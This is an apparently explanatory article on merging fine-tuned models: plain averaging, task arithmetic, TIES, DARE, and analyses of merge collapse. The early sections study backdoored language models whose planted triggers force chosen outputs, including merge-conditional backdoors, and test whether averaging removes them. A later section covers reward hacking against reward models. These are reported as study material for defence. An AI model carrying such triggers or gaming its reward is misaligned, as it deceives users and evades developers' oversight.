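| Inserted sentence | 100.0 | 34.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Sentence structure | 95.7 | 38.5 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| Synonyms | 97.9 | 66.1 | 37.2 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
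| Words typical of one label | 81.5 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

Averaging a compromised model with one clean model left most triggers working far more often than the floor. Averaging five compromised models, without any clean model, brought every trigger's success rate much closer to the floor. All five models had learned to answer "negative" in response to a trigger, but their triggers differed, which was enough to make the defects unshared. Accuracy on normal reviews stayed at about 93 percent throughout.

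Each trigger had half of its original strength in the average of two models and a fifth in the average of five. The number of models could therefore explain the whole difference, so the comparison doesn't show that compromised partners are better than clean ones.

The merged model came closer to matching a clean model on some tasks than on others. When the task was sorting news stories by topic, averaging all six models cut the planted defects' mean success rate from 91.0 to 2.8 percent, compared with 2.1 percent for a clean model. When the task was judging whether a passage answers a question, the rate fell from 98.9 to 26.5 percent, still 11 points above the clean model's rate.

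More elaborate merging made little difference. TIES, which drops small changes and resolves sign conflicts before merging, left an average success rate of 22.8 percent on the film reviews, compared with 23.1 percent for plain averaging. When the clean models came from other review datasets, TIES was less effective than plain averaging at removing the triggers. Resolving sign conflicts therefore doesn't seem to be what removes a trigger.

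The defence was weaker when the compromised model had trained for longer than its partner. Arora and colleagues paired clean and compromised models that had trained for three, six or nine passes over the data. When the compromised model had nine passes and the clean one had three, the trigger still worked 67.3 percent of the time, far more often than in the other pairings. This is probably because longer training produces a larger task vector, so half of it is still a large change. When they averaged all six models and varied the training lengths at random, the trigger's success rates stayed close to the clean model's. Averaging more models therefore gives some protection against one that has trained unusually long.

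Arora and colleagues also tested averaging on larger models, Llama 2 and Mistral with 7 billion parameters, and it reduced the success rates of the film-review triggers to about the same levels as on BERT. They then tested a language model compromised to respond to a trigger by writing a harmful text chosen in advance. It did so for 98.5 percent of the prompts containing the trigger, and averaging it with one clean model reduced this to 2.0 percent.

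None of these attackers had planned for merging, and triggers designed to survive it are much harder to remove. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) studies such triggers in recent language models. In *From Parameters to Feature Space* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), one such trigger worked 98 percent of the time in a merge that added the scaled task vectors of six image models. Averaging may still help against accidental defects, or against attackers who expected the model to be used alone, but it is not a general defence against an attacker who knows the model will be merged.

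### Wrong labels and reward hacking

Developers often improve a language model through reinforcement learning, using a second model, called a reward model, to score its answers roughly as human judges would. The language model can raise its score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes instead of giving better answers. This is called reward hacking, and needlessly long answers are a common result. If several reward models make different mistakes, their average should be harder to exploit.

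Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, tested this at Google DeepMind with reward models for summaries of Reddit posts. A larger language model, used in place of human judges, labeled which of two summaries was better. To plant errors, the researchers swapped 25 percent of these labels in the training data. They fine-tuned pairs of reward models on this data and compared averaging their weights with averaging their scores.

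The weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the ensemble did. It was slightly worse on the correctly labelled training examples, but better on summaries from models that hadn't supplied any training data. The differences were a few percentage points, so averaging two models reduced the memorisation without eliminating it.

This result doesn't fully fit the rule about shared and unshared knowledge. Both reward models had trained on the same wrong labels, just as all the GPT-2 copies had trained on the same 1,000 passages, but the GPT-2 average remembered those passages almost perfectly. Ramé and colleagues suggest that each run memorises the wrong labels in its own way. The degree of memorisation probably matters too. The GPT-2 copies had trained on their passages ten times, while the reward models in the main example matched the swapped labels less than half the time.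 Two models that learn only part of the same bad data may learn different parts of it, or store the same part in different weights.

To study reward hacking, Ramé and colleagues trained language models against single reward models and against averages of two, six and ten. They measured summary quality with a larger reward model not used in training. Quality rose, then collapsed as the language model learned to exploit its reward model. Averaging more reward models improved the summaries and delayed the collapse, but didn't prevent it. Going from six to ten delayed it further without raising peak quality, perhaps because the four extra models were less accurate.

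In a direct comparison, summaries from a language model trained against the six-model average beat those from one trained against the best single reward model 79.4 percent of the time. The judge was the same large model that had labelled the training data. If that model is biased, for example toward long summaries, the comparison would favour summaries that fit the bias and would not reveal it.

Ramé and colleagues point out that if every reward model relies on length, the average probably will too. More recent work suggests that this concern is realistic. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on 25 overlapping samples from each of two human preference datasets. The models relied too heavily on simple cues such as an answer's length and whether it complied with the request. They also learned peculiarities of the datasets, such as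 the style of particular language models whose answers people had tended to prefer. The study did not test averaging, but a fault that recurs when people retrain on similar data is likely to be shared, and averaging would probably leave it in place.

### Why a diluted defect vanishes or only weakens

Averaging diluted each planted defect to 1/K of its strength, which made some defects disappear almost completely but only weakened others. Much of the difference comes from how sharply a behaviour responds to changes in the weights.

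A classifier picks the label with the highest score, so a trigger changes the label only if it outweighs the evidence in the review. Suppose a review's wording favours "positive" by 4 points and a strong trigger pushes the score 12 points towards "negative". If the push shrinks in proportion to the change in weights, the results are as follows.

| Models in the average | Push from a strong trigger | Answer | Push from a weaker trigger | Answer |
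|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | Negative | 6 | Negative |
| 2 | 6 | Negative | 3 | Positive |
| 3 | 4 | Tie | 2 | Positive |
| 4 | 3 | Positive | 1.5 | Positive |

The strong trigger still works at half strength, but at a quarter strength it no longer changes the answer. The weaker trigger already fails in an average of two models. A real test set contains both clear and borderline reviews, so the success rate falls gradually as the trigger weakens.

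Arora and colleagues found a similar pattern when they averaged a compromised film-review model with clean models trained on other reviews. With one clean model, trained on IMDB film reviews, the compromised model made up half of the average, and the rare-word trigger still worked 99.5 percent of the time. Adding a model trained on Yelp reviews reduced the compromised model's share to a third and the trigger's success rate to 53.8 percent. Adding one trained on Amazon reviews as well reduced the share to a quarter and the success rate to 13.1 percent.

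When the single clean model was instead the one trained on Amazon reviews, the same trigger worked 78.0 percent of the time, and with a clean model trained on the original film reviews it worked 59.3 percent of the time. The trigger was at half strength in all three cases, so the clean model's own changes must also have affected how often it worked.

A network's layers can make the drop steeper. Ramé and colleagues analyse a simplified network in which one layer detects a feature of the input and the next layer uses it. Each training run either learns the feature or ignores it, and p is the probability that a run learns it. In an ensemble of many such networks, the feature's influence on the score is multiplied by p. When one averages the weights, the first layer detects the feature at strength p and the second layer responds to it at strength p, so its influence is multiplied by

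p × p = p².

In a network with L layers, they expect this to become p raised to the power L. With two layers, a feature that 90 percent of runs learn keeps 81 percent of its influence, while one that 20 percent learn keeps 4 percent. By the same arithmetic, a defect in one of five models would keep a fifth of its influence in an ensemble and a twenty-fifth in a soup. The analysis assumes that features are entirely separate and that a run learns each one fully or not at all, so the exact powers shouldn't be taken literally. But it explains how averaging weights can suppress rare features more than averaging outputs does.

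Other behaviours have no threshold, so they weaken gradually. For example, the probability that a model assigns to a memorised passage can take any value. In the GPT-2 experiment, taking logarithms turns the ratios back into differences in loss. On that scale, averages of two, three and four models kept about 47, 28 and 18 percent of the original memorisation, slightly less than the 50, 33 and 25 percent that simple dilution would give. The age bias also shrank roughly in proportion to the age-biased model's weight. When that model had 30 percent of the weight, the merged model kept 34 percent of the original gap.

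A single merge can show both patterns. After Arora and colleagues averaged a compromised language model with a clean one, the merged model almost never wrote the harmful text. But the compromised model was also worse at ordinary tasks, and averaging repaired only about half of that damage on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The clean model scored 61.8 percent, the compromised one 50.0 percent and the merged one 55.5 percent.

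A defect can therefore seem to be gone in a test that records only the model's final answers, even though it still shifts the scores behind those answers. In principle, the remaining shift could change the answer on an input where the evidence is weak.

Zaman and colleagues suggest that a threshold could also explain why averaging improves accuracy in general. Skills that many models share would stay strong enough to work, while mistakes that only one model makes would become too weak to matter. By the same reasoning, a useful skill that only one model has would also become too weak to work.

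The threshold also makes the merge coefficients important. In the table above, a strong trigger fails in an average of four models because its push falls from 12 to 3. If a developer instead gives each of the four task vectors a coefficient of one half, to keep the models' specialities strong, the push is 6 and the trigger works.

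## The view that fine-tunes interfere

Developers often merge models to combine their skills. They usually want to keep the part of a task vector that only one model has, but averaging eight specialists cuts that part to an eighth of its size. On this view, the same weakening that removes a planted shortcut also damages the skills developers want to combine, and the damage is worse when several models have moved the same weights in different directions.

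In *TIES-Merging*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small CLIP model separately on eight image tasks, such as recognising traffic signs. The eight models had a mean accuracy of 90.5 percent on their own tasks, but the model made by simply averaging their weights scored 65.8 percent. Ilharco and colleagues measured the base model at 48.3 percent on the same tasks, so averaging lost more than half of what fine-tuning had gained.

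### Adding instead of averaging

The simplest remedy is to add the task vectors with a merge coefficient λ larger than the 1/K of a plain average, an operation that Ilharco and colleagues called task arithmetic. With each task vector split into a shared part s and a private part uₖ, as before, the merged model has the weights

θ₀ + λK s + λ(u₁ + … + u_K).

With eight models and λ = 0.4, each private part keeps 40 percent of its strength, instead of 12.5 percent under averaging, but the shared part becomes 3.2 times as large as in any one model. λ has to be large enough to preserve private skills without making the shared part too large.

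In Yadav and colleagues' tests, the merge of the eight small CLIP models scored 60.4 percent with λ fixed at 0.4, a value that Ilharco and colleagues had recommended. This was worse than the plain average. Tuning λ on held-out examples raised the score to 70.1 percent.

Merging only two models is much easier. When Ilharco and colleagues added pairs of image task vectors, the merged models kept 98.9 percent of the specialists' accuracy on average. They also searched 427 public models for task vectors to add to T5 language models already fine-tuned on four tasks, but this helped less. The best vectors raised the average score from 78.1 to 78.6.

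A negative coefficient removes a behaviour. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic online comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8 to 57 percent. They then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. Toxic outputs fell to 0.8 percent, while perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size had no effect. On image tasks, subtraction cut a larger CLIP model's average accuracy on the unwanted task from 64.8 to 19.0 percent and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points.

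Subtraction removes a defect more directly than averaging does, but unlike averaging, it requires the developer to know what the defect is and be able to train a model to show it.

Task vectors can also be combined by analogy. Ilharco and colleagues started with a T5 model trained to judge Amazon reviews, then added a task vector learned from unlabelled Yelp reviews and subtracted one learned from unlabelled Amazon reviews. Accuracy on Yelp reviews rose from 92.3 to 93.0 percent, close to the 93.4 percent of a model trained on labelled Yelp reviews.

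Sums like these work only if each task vector mainly changes the model's outputs on inputs from its own task. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) identifies this condition and calls it weight disentanglement. Fine-tuning a linearised version of CLIP, in which the output is a linear function of the weights, strengthened this property and improved the merges. Nearly orthogonal task vectors can still lack it, because they can both change the output for the same picture.

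### Small changes and opposite signs

Yadav and colleagues described two ways in which merging weakens a useful change. One involves redundant changes, the many small adjustments that fine-tuning makes without any benefit. Suppose one model depends on a change of +0.8 to a weight, and three others moved the same weight by +0.01. The average change is about +0.2. Yadav and colleagues count this as interference, but it is dilution, because the average would still be about +0.2 if the other three models had not changed the weight at all.

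"TIES-Merging: Resolving Interference When Merging Models" shows how much of a task vector is redundant by keeping only the largest 20 percent of the changes in each of eleven models and resetting the rest to the base values. Performance stayed about the same.

The other way fine-tunes interfere is through sign conflict, where one model's fine-tuning raises a weight and another's lowers it. Yadav and colleagues found these conflicts even between just two models, and even after discarding the small changes. The share of weights in conflict rose as they merged more models. They also found conflicts between models fine-tuned for the same task.

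They then tested whether signs matter by reversing some of them at random within a single model. The more of the largest changes they reversed, the worse the model performed, while reversing the smallest 70 or 80 percent made little difference. This test is harsher than merging, because reversing a change of +0.4 puts the weight 0.4 below its base value, whereas averaging that change with a negative one puts the weight between the two models' values.

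### TIES step by step

Yadav and colleagues designed TIES to deal with both problems. The name stands for "trim, elect sign and merge", and the method has three steps:

1. Trim each task vector by keeping its largest entries, typically the top 20 percent by absolute size, and setting the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the trimmed entries and take the sign of the total. This is the elected sign.
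3. For each weight, average only the entries that have the elected sign, ignoring the zeros and the entries of opposite sign.

One then multiplies the result by a merge coefficient and adds it to the base. The example below merges three models with four weights each, keeps the two largest entries of each task vector, and uses a coefficient of 1.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
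| Task vector of A | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Task vector of B | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Task vector of C | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| A after trimming | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B after trimming | 0.7 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| C after trimming | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Total of trimmed entries | +2.4 | 0 | −0.2 | +0.9 |
| TIES | 0.8 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.9 |
| Plain mean | 0.8 | 0 | −0.13 | 0.3 |

All three models move the first weight in the same direction, so TIES and the plain mean give the same result. They move the third weight in different directions. The mean change there is close to zero, while TIES applies B's full change of −0.6. This is good for B but worse than the mean for A, which moved the weight the other way.

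The fourth weight matters most for defects. Only C changed it, so the plain mean shrinks the change from 0.9 to 0.3, while TIES keeps it at 0.9. TIES therefore makes the merged model more likely to retain any behavior of C's that depends on that change, whether it is translating Polish or responding to a hidden trigger. TIES uses only the size and sign of each change, so it can't distinguish a skill from a defect.

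A single model can outweigh a majority, because the elected sign depends on the size of the changes as well as the number of models. If two models moved a weight by +0.4 and a third moved it by −0.9, the total is −0.1, so TIES applies the full −0.9. The plain mean would be −0.03. A model with unusually large changes, whether from overtraining or an attacker, can therefore override two sound ones.

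This prediction applies only when a defect depends on large changes to weights that the other models mostly left alone or changed less. Arora and colleagues' results on hidden triggers fit the prediction only partly, since TIES sometimes removed the triggers about as well as plain averaging did.

### What TIES gained

In their main experiments, Yadav and colleagues merged models for seven language tasks or eight image tasks. They tuned the coefficients for task arithmetic and TIES on held-out examples. The figures are average scores on the tasks the constituent models were trained for.

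| | T5-Base | T5-Large | Small CLIP | Large CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fine-tuned models | 82.8 | 88.8 | 90.5 | 94.2 |
| One model trained on all tasks | 83.6 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 93.5 |
| Plain average | 65.9 | 59.6 | 65.8 | 79.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 73.2 | 73.3 | 70.1 | 84.5 |
| TIES | 73.9 | 76.9 | 73.6 | 86.0 |

TIES was the best merging method in every column, but it still scored 8 to 17 points below the separate models. Training one model on all the tasks nearly closed that gap, so the network had enough capacity for all the skills, and the loss came from merging.

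Most of TIES's improvement over the plain average came from scaling. Task arithmetic moves the weights in the same direction as the average and changes only how far they move, but it accounts for more than half of TIES's advantage in every column and about nine-tenths for T5-Base. Without tuning, TIES did worse than task arithmetic on T5-Base (69.7 against 73.2), though it did much better on the small CLIP model.

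Yadav and colleagues also removed one part of TIES at a time, using models fine-tuned with (IA)³, a lightweight method that trains only a small set of multipliers. The full method scored 70.7 on held-out examples. It scored 69.6 without the sign election, 67.5 when the zeros left by trimming counted towards the average, and 65.5 when the merge coefficient was fixed at 1. So diluting the average with zeros and fixing the coefficient each lowered the score more than ignoring sign conflict did.

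One result suggests that signs matter a great deal. When Yadav and colleagues took the signs from a model trained on all eleven tasks together, instead of electing them, the merged model's test score rose from 66.4 to 72.0, slightly above the separate models' average of 71.4. The elected signs were evidently often wrong, but getting the right ones required training the joint model that merging is supposed to make unnecessary.

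TIES also improved merges of models trained for the same task, where the independence argument should favour plain averaging. Yadav and colleagues merged ten public BERT models for each of three language tasks. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the plain average scored 59.9, an ensemble 70.8, task arithmetic 71.8 and TIES 72.2. Nearly all of the improvement over the plain average again came from scaling. Averaging weights did much worse than averaging outputs, perhaps because these public models had less in common than the near-identical runs in the most successful soups.

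Later results have been less favourable to TIES. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) reports that merging eight T5-Large models gave an average loss of 26.8 with TIES and 26.3 with plain averaging.

### DARE: dropping changes at random

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, proposed a stranger way to thin out task vectors. Their method, DARE (short for "drop and rescale"), drops each entry at random with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. An entry δ therefore becomes

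- 0, with probability p
- δ/(1 − p), with probability 1 − p.

The mean of the new entry is

(1 − p) × δ/(1 − p) = δ,

so on average nothing changes. The mean of its square is (1 − p) × δ²/(1 − p)², or δ²/(1 − p). Subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance:

δ²/(1 − p) − δ² = δ² × p/(1 − p).

If p is 0.9, each surviving entry is ten times its original size and the variance is 9δ², so the typical error is three times the original entry. A network can tolerate such errors because each unit adds up many inputs. If 10,000 entries contribute equally and in the same direction to a unit, the typical error in their sum is about 3 percent. The relative error is larger when the contributions partly cancel.

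Yu and colleagues proved that DARE preserves the mean output of a linear layer, and found that they could drop 90 percent of the changes from many fine-tuned models with little effect on performance. A 70-billion-parameter mathematics model still worked well with 99 percent of its changes dropped, but the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions failed at that level. Without rescaling, dropping even 30 or 40 percent of the changes noticeably worsened results.

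The method also fails when the changes are large. Most of the fine-tuned models had moved each weight by less than 0.002. Yu and colleagues found larger changes in one coding model when they compared it with Llama 2, because an intermediate model had undergone extensive extra training on code. Many of the changes exceeded 0.01, and dropping 10 percent of all its changes cut the model's score on a programming test from 63.4 percent to zero. This result fits the variance formula, in which the random error grows in proportion to the size of the change.

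Yu and colleagues hoped that DARE would reduce interference, since two task vectors seldom change the same weight once most of their entries have been dropped. But DARE leaves the mean of the merged weight unchanged. Suppose one model changed a weight by +0.4 and another by −0.3, and both drop 90 percent of their entries at random and multiply the rest by ten before the merge adds them. The mean change to that weight is +0.1, the same as without DARE.

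| Entries that survive | Probability | Combined change |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81% | 0 |
| Only the first model's | 9% | +4 |
| Only the second model's | 9% | −3 |
| Both | 1% | +1 |

The mean is +0.1, the same as plain addition gives. DARE scatters the two models' changes across different weights, but where a unit adds up many of these weights, the opposing effects still mostly cancel. By the same reasoning, DARE used alone doesn't tend to remove a defect.

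The main merging experiment combined three models fine-tuned from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, one for following instructions, one for mathematics and one for code. These are some of the results, in percent.

| Merge | Method | Instructions | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Each specialist alone | 67.2 | 64.2 | 23.8 |
| Instructions and mathematics | Task arithmetic | 67.0 | 66.3 | 28.7 |
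| | Task arithmetic with DARE | 67.5 | 66.3 | 26.8 |
| | TIES | 68.6 | 15.8 | 37.8 |
| | TIES with DARE | 68.7 | 36.2 | 36.6 |
| Mathematics and code | Task arithmetic | – | 64.7 | 8.5 |
| | Task arithmetic with DARE | – | 65.1 | 10.4 |
| All three | Task arithmetic | 69.0 | 58.5 | 18.3 |
| | Task arithmetic with DARE | 69.3 | 56.5 | 23.2 |
| | TIES | 65.9 | 62.6 | 22.0 |
| | TIES with DARE | 72.5 | 58.0 | 29.3 |

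Simple addition merged the instruction and mathematics models with almost no loss, and the merged model was slightly better at mathematics than the specialist. Merging the mathematics and code models the same way cut the code score by almost two-thirds, and DARE recovered little of it. Yu and colleagues partly blame the code specialist, which scored 23.8 percent on programming, against 36.6 percent for the instruction model. When TIES merged the mathematics and instruction models, the result kept less than a quarter of the specialist's mathematics score, so a method designed to prevent interference can also badly damage a skill.

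Adding DARE helped TIES more than it helped task arithmetic. On the older BERT and RoBERTa models, DARE changed the average results of five merging methods by −0.03 to +0.84 percent. Yu and colleagues also used DARE to make a 7-billion-parameter model that ranked first on a public leaderboard in January 2024. Its average score was 75.5, compared with 75.3 for one of its source models.

### Adding more models

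Researchers disagree about whether merging more models makes the result better or worse, partly because they measure different things. Ilharco and colleagues scored every merge on all eight image tasks and found that performance rose as they added task vectors. Yadav and colleagues scored each merge only on the tasks its models were trained for and found that performance fell. These results are compatible because a merge of two specialists contains no model trained on the other six tasks, so adding a third specialist can raise the average across all eight while lowering performance on the first two.

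The same caution applies to the smooth improvement that Wang and colleagues found when merging up to nine experts. Their cross-domain loss averages all nine subjects, including those whose experts aren't in the merge. This average can fall even if merging weakens the algebra expert's skill in algebra.

Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) measured both effects in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* They fine-tuned Google's PaLM-2 language models, with 1 to 64 billion parameters, on eight kinds of task, including summarising and answering questions. They then merged two, four, six or eight of these specialists at a time, making three random selections for each number. They scored the merged models on a scale where 1 means the merged model matched each specialist on its own task.

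| Base model, 8 billion parameters | Two specialists | Eight specialists |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| PaLM-2 already trained to follow instructions | 0.91 | 0.86 |

In these merges, which used task arithmetic, models fine-tuned from the plain base model lost most of their skill, while those fine-tuned from its instruction-trained version lost little. Yadav and colleagues suggest that instruction training separates the weights responsible for different tasks. Another possible reason is that an instruction-trained model can already do much of each task, so less of the performance depends on the weight changes specific to each fine-tuned model.

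Larger models generally merged better. When the models had 64 billion parameters and an instruction-trained base, plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and a combination of TIES and DARE all performed about equally well. The elaborate methods' advantage on small models may therefore not hold on large ones.

Merged models usually outperformed the base model on tasks that none of the specialists had trained for. With the instruction-trained base, performance on these tasks rose with the number of specialists in the merge, and merges of more than six large specialists outperformed a single model trained on all eight kinds of task. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to averaging out the models' noise, which is also how supporters of the opposing view would explain it. A merge can therefore improve general ability while weakening the specialists' skills.

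Newer models still lose some skill when merged. In *SimMerge*, Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues (2026) merged 7-billion-parameter versions of Cohere's Command A that specialised in code, mathematics, several languages, or using tools and retrieved information. For each pair, they trained a small predictor to choose between plain averaging, TIES, and SLERP, which follows an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line. Even with the predictor choosing the method, merges of two models scored 14.5 percent below the relevant specialist, merges of three 16.0 percent below, and merges of four 17.9 percent below.

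No single method was reliably best. Among the 240 pairs used to train the predictor, plain averaging was best for 96, SLERP for 88 and TIES for 56. On a separate set of pairs, TIES recovered 83.3 percent of the mathematics specialist's advantage over its partner, but its merges were worse than the partner on multilingual tasks. When Bolton and colleagues used the same predictor on three-way merges of 111-billion-parameter models, the loss was 7.8 percent, compared with 12.4 to 14.5 percent when they used any one method throughout.

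Hitit and colleagues got small gains by adding the task vectors of public fine-tunes (task arithmetic), but when they used TIES on the same models, performance stayed close to the base model's. The coefficients probably explain part of this difference, since they used 1 for task arithmetic and 0.1 for TIES. They also trimmed 90 percent of the changes before applying TIES, which left little that could help or harm performance.

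Overtraining hurts merges made with task arithmetic, TIES or DARE, as well as plain averages. According to *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), training image models eight times longer raised their accuracy from 88.4 to 90.0 percent but made merges using those three methods about 3 percent less accurate.

### Trading one skill for another

A developer can protect a skill by giving more weight to the model that has it, but this usually weakens the other skills. Unequal weighting isn't always obvious. Bolton and colleagues merged three or four models by combining two, then merging the result with the next, using equal shares each time. With plain averaging, this gives the last of three models half of the total weight and the first two a quarter each, so the merge order determines which models' skills are diluted most.

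In their experiments, using the predictor's order instead of a random one recovered an extra 47 percentage points of the code specialist's advantage over its partners, while the improvement for mathematics was 16 points. Some of this may come from SLERP and TIES themselves, since their results depend on order for other reasons too.

*ACLArena* tests the trade-off more directly, in a model trained to act as an agent. It trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in four successive stages: mathematics, using a search engine, customer service for an online shop, and following precise instructions. It then averaged the base model with one checkpoint for each skill. An equal merge gave each of the five models 20 percent of the weight, while the other merges gave one checkpoint 60 percent and the rest 10 percent each.

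| Merge | Mathematics | Search | Customer service | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 10.6 | 37.0 | 11.1 | 67.8 | 31.6 |
| 60% mathematics | 18.1 | 18.5 | 2.0 | 49.7 | 22.1 |
| 60% search | 10.8 | 44.5 | 0.9 | 61.9 | 29.5 |
| 60% customer service | 8.5 | 16.3 | 17.6 | 40.3 | 20.7 |
| 60% instructions | 0.8 | 29.1 | 5.9 | 79.5 | 28.8 |
| Checkpoint from that skill's own stage | 25.8 | 45.2 | 34.0 | 84.8 | – |

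Every skill did best when its own checkpoint had 60 percent of the weight, but each of these merges had a lower average score than the equal-weight merge. At that weight, search was almost as good as in its own checkpoint, but customer service fell to about half its original score.

The weights always added up to 1, so giving one checkpoint more meant giving the others less. Some of the trade-off is therefore dilution, and the table can't show how much comes from conflicting changes. *ACLArena* also describes the merged models as successive checkpoints of one training run, with each stage built on the previous one. They are less independent than models that separate teams fine-tuned from the same base.

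The skills could coexist better in one set of weights than any of these merges suggests. The checkpoint at the end of the four stages scored 10.2 in mathematics, 33.5 in search, 29.6 in customer service and 84.8 in following instructions. Training it further, with the earlier checkpoints as teachers, raised mathematics to 21.3 and search to 45.2, lowered customer service to 27.7, and left instruction following almost unchanged at 84.6. Another method, which kept a small separate set of weights for each skill and switched between them according to the task, scored 21.0, 49.7, 32.9 and 85.0 in the same order.

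## Whether opposed signs or the size of the changes ruins a merge

A merged model can lose some of its constituents' skills and still be useful, but in merge collapse it performs far worse than the base model. Recent experiments suggest that collapse depends much more on the size of the weight changes than on sign conflict, although TIES and similar methods are based on the premise that sign conflict is a main cause of bad merges.

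### What a merge costs one constituent

Moayedikia (2026), in *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models*, works out how much a merge raises the loss on one constituent's task. The difference between the merged weights and the weights of constituent k is

dₖ = (λₖ − 1)τₖ + (the sum of λⱼτⱼ over the other constituents).

The first part is what the merge took away from the constituent's own task vector, and the second is what the other constituents added. Suppose fine-tuning brought constituent k to the bottom of a valley in its own loss. Close to the bottom, the loss rises with the square of the distance, and it rises faster in directions where the valley is steeper. Write ‖x‖²_H for the squared length of x when each direction counts in proportion to that steepness, or curvature. The extra loss on task k is then about ½Ωₖ, where Ωₖ = ‖dₖ‖²_H. Moayedikia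 calls Ωₖ the interference functional. Multiplying out the square gives three terms:

- Overlap is the squared length of what the other constituents added, so it is large if they moved weights to which task k is sensitive.
- Alignment is 2(λₖ − 1) times the curvature-weighted product of τₖ and the others' contribution. With λₖ below 1, it adds to the loss when the others pull against constituent k and reduces it when they pull the same way.
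- Shrinkage is (λₖ − 1)²‖τₖ‖²_H, the cost of scaling down the constituent's own task vector.

In the plain average of two models, both coefficients are ½ and d₁ is (τ₂ − τ₁)/2. Squaring that and halving the result gives an extra loss of

⅛‖τ₁ − τ₂‖²_H.

In the argument for model soups, averaging helps more when the models are further apart, because they were trained on the same task and have different errors. Here each model has learned a different task, so any distance between them makes the merged model worse.

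The formula allows a comparison of signs with size. Suppose both task vectors have length a and the curvature is 1 in every direction.

| How the two task vectors point | Extra loss of the average | With a = 1 | With a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same way | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At right angles | a²/4 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| In opposite directions | a²/2 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Completely opposed task vectors cause twice as much extra loss as unrelated ones, while tripling the length of the task vectors causes nine times as much. Signs matter even less if a developer adds two task vectors at full strength, because λₖ − 1 is then zero and the alignment term disappears. The extra loss on the first task is then ½‖τ₂‖²_H, whichever way τ₁ points.

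These formulas are accurate only near the minimum of the loss. Moayedikia tested the approximation on a small classifier with 15 parameters, where the true loss is easy to compute. The median error was 2.9 percent when the second model's task vector was added at a tenth of its strength, 22 percent at full strength, and 38 percent at double strength.

### Why cancellation alone can't cause a collapse

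If two changes to a weight cancel exactly, that weight returns to its value in the base model. If this happened at every weight, the merged model would be the base model. It would lose everything the fine-tuned models learned, but it would be no worse than the base.

Partial cancellation doesn't cause a collapse in this picture either. If all the tasks have the same curvature, the base model's mean squared distance from the constituents is the mean of ‖τₖ‖². The plain average's is smaller by the squared length of the average task vector, so it does at least as well as the base over all the tasks together. If a merge does worse than the base, there must be another cause. The tasks may differ in curvature, the coefficients may be too large, the tests may cover abilities that fine-tuning damaged, or the changes may be so large that the valley picture no longer holds.

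A network that multiplies a signal by two weights in a row shows how large changes can ruin a merge. Both weights are 1 in the base model. Constituent A doubles the first weight and halves the second, and constituent B does the reverse, so the signal comes out unchanged in all three models. Averaging A and B makes both weights 1.25, so the merged model makes the signal 56 percent too strong and is worse than the base and both constituents.

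If A had instead multiplied the first weight by 1.1 and divided the second by 1.1, and B had again done the reverse, the pattern of signs would be the same, but the average would make the signal only 0.9 percent too strong. Opposed signs contribute to the error in both cases, but the size of the changes determines whether the error matters.

*M-Loss* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for nonlinear activation functions. It estimates the gap between the output a unit gives when two models' inputs to it are averaged and the average of its two separate outputs. The expected gap grows with the square of how much fine-tuning changed those inputs. The derivation assumes that this change is small compared with the inputs' usual range, so it helps explain why lightly fine-tuned models merge well but can't predict what happens to heavily trained ones.

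### Predicting collapse from the weights

In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) looked for a warning sign that developers could compute before merging models. For each weight, they calculate P, the mean of the squared changes across the constituent models, and S, the square of the mean change. The difference, I = P − S, is the variance of the changes.

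| Changes in two constituents | P | S | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 and +0.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| +0.4 and 0 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| +0.4 and −0.4 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |

Lee and colleagues call I "interference", but "variance" is a safer name because I describes the weights and doesn't measure any loss of behaviour. For two models, I equals a quarter of the squared difference between their changes, which is Moayedikia's functional for a plain average without the curvature.

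Their score is

c√(I/K),

with I averaged over all the merged weights. It relies on the same result as model soups, that averaging K independent disturbances divides their variance by K. The measured I stands in for the variance of the disturbances, and c is a further multiplier that they apply after averaging. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the calculation takes about two minutes on an ordinary processor.

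Their merges differ from a plain average in three ways. First, they shorten every task vector to the length of the shortest one. Second, they normally set c to 1/K, so in a merge of two models each gets a coefficient of about ¼ instead of ½. Third, they merge only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and leave the attention layers, which combine information across tokens, unchanged from the base model.

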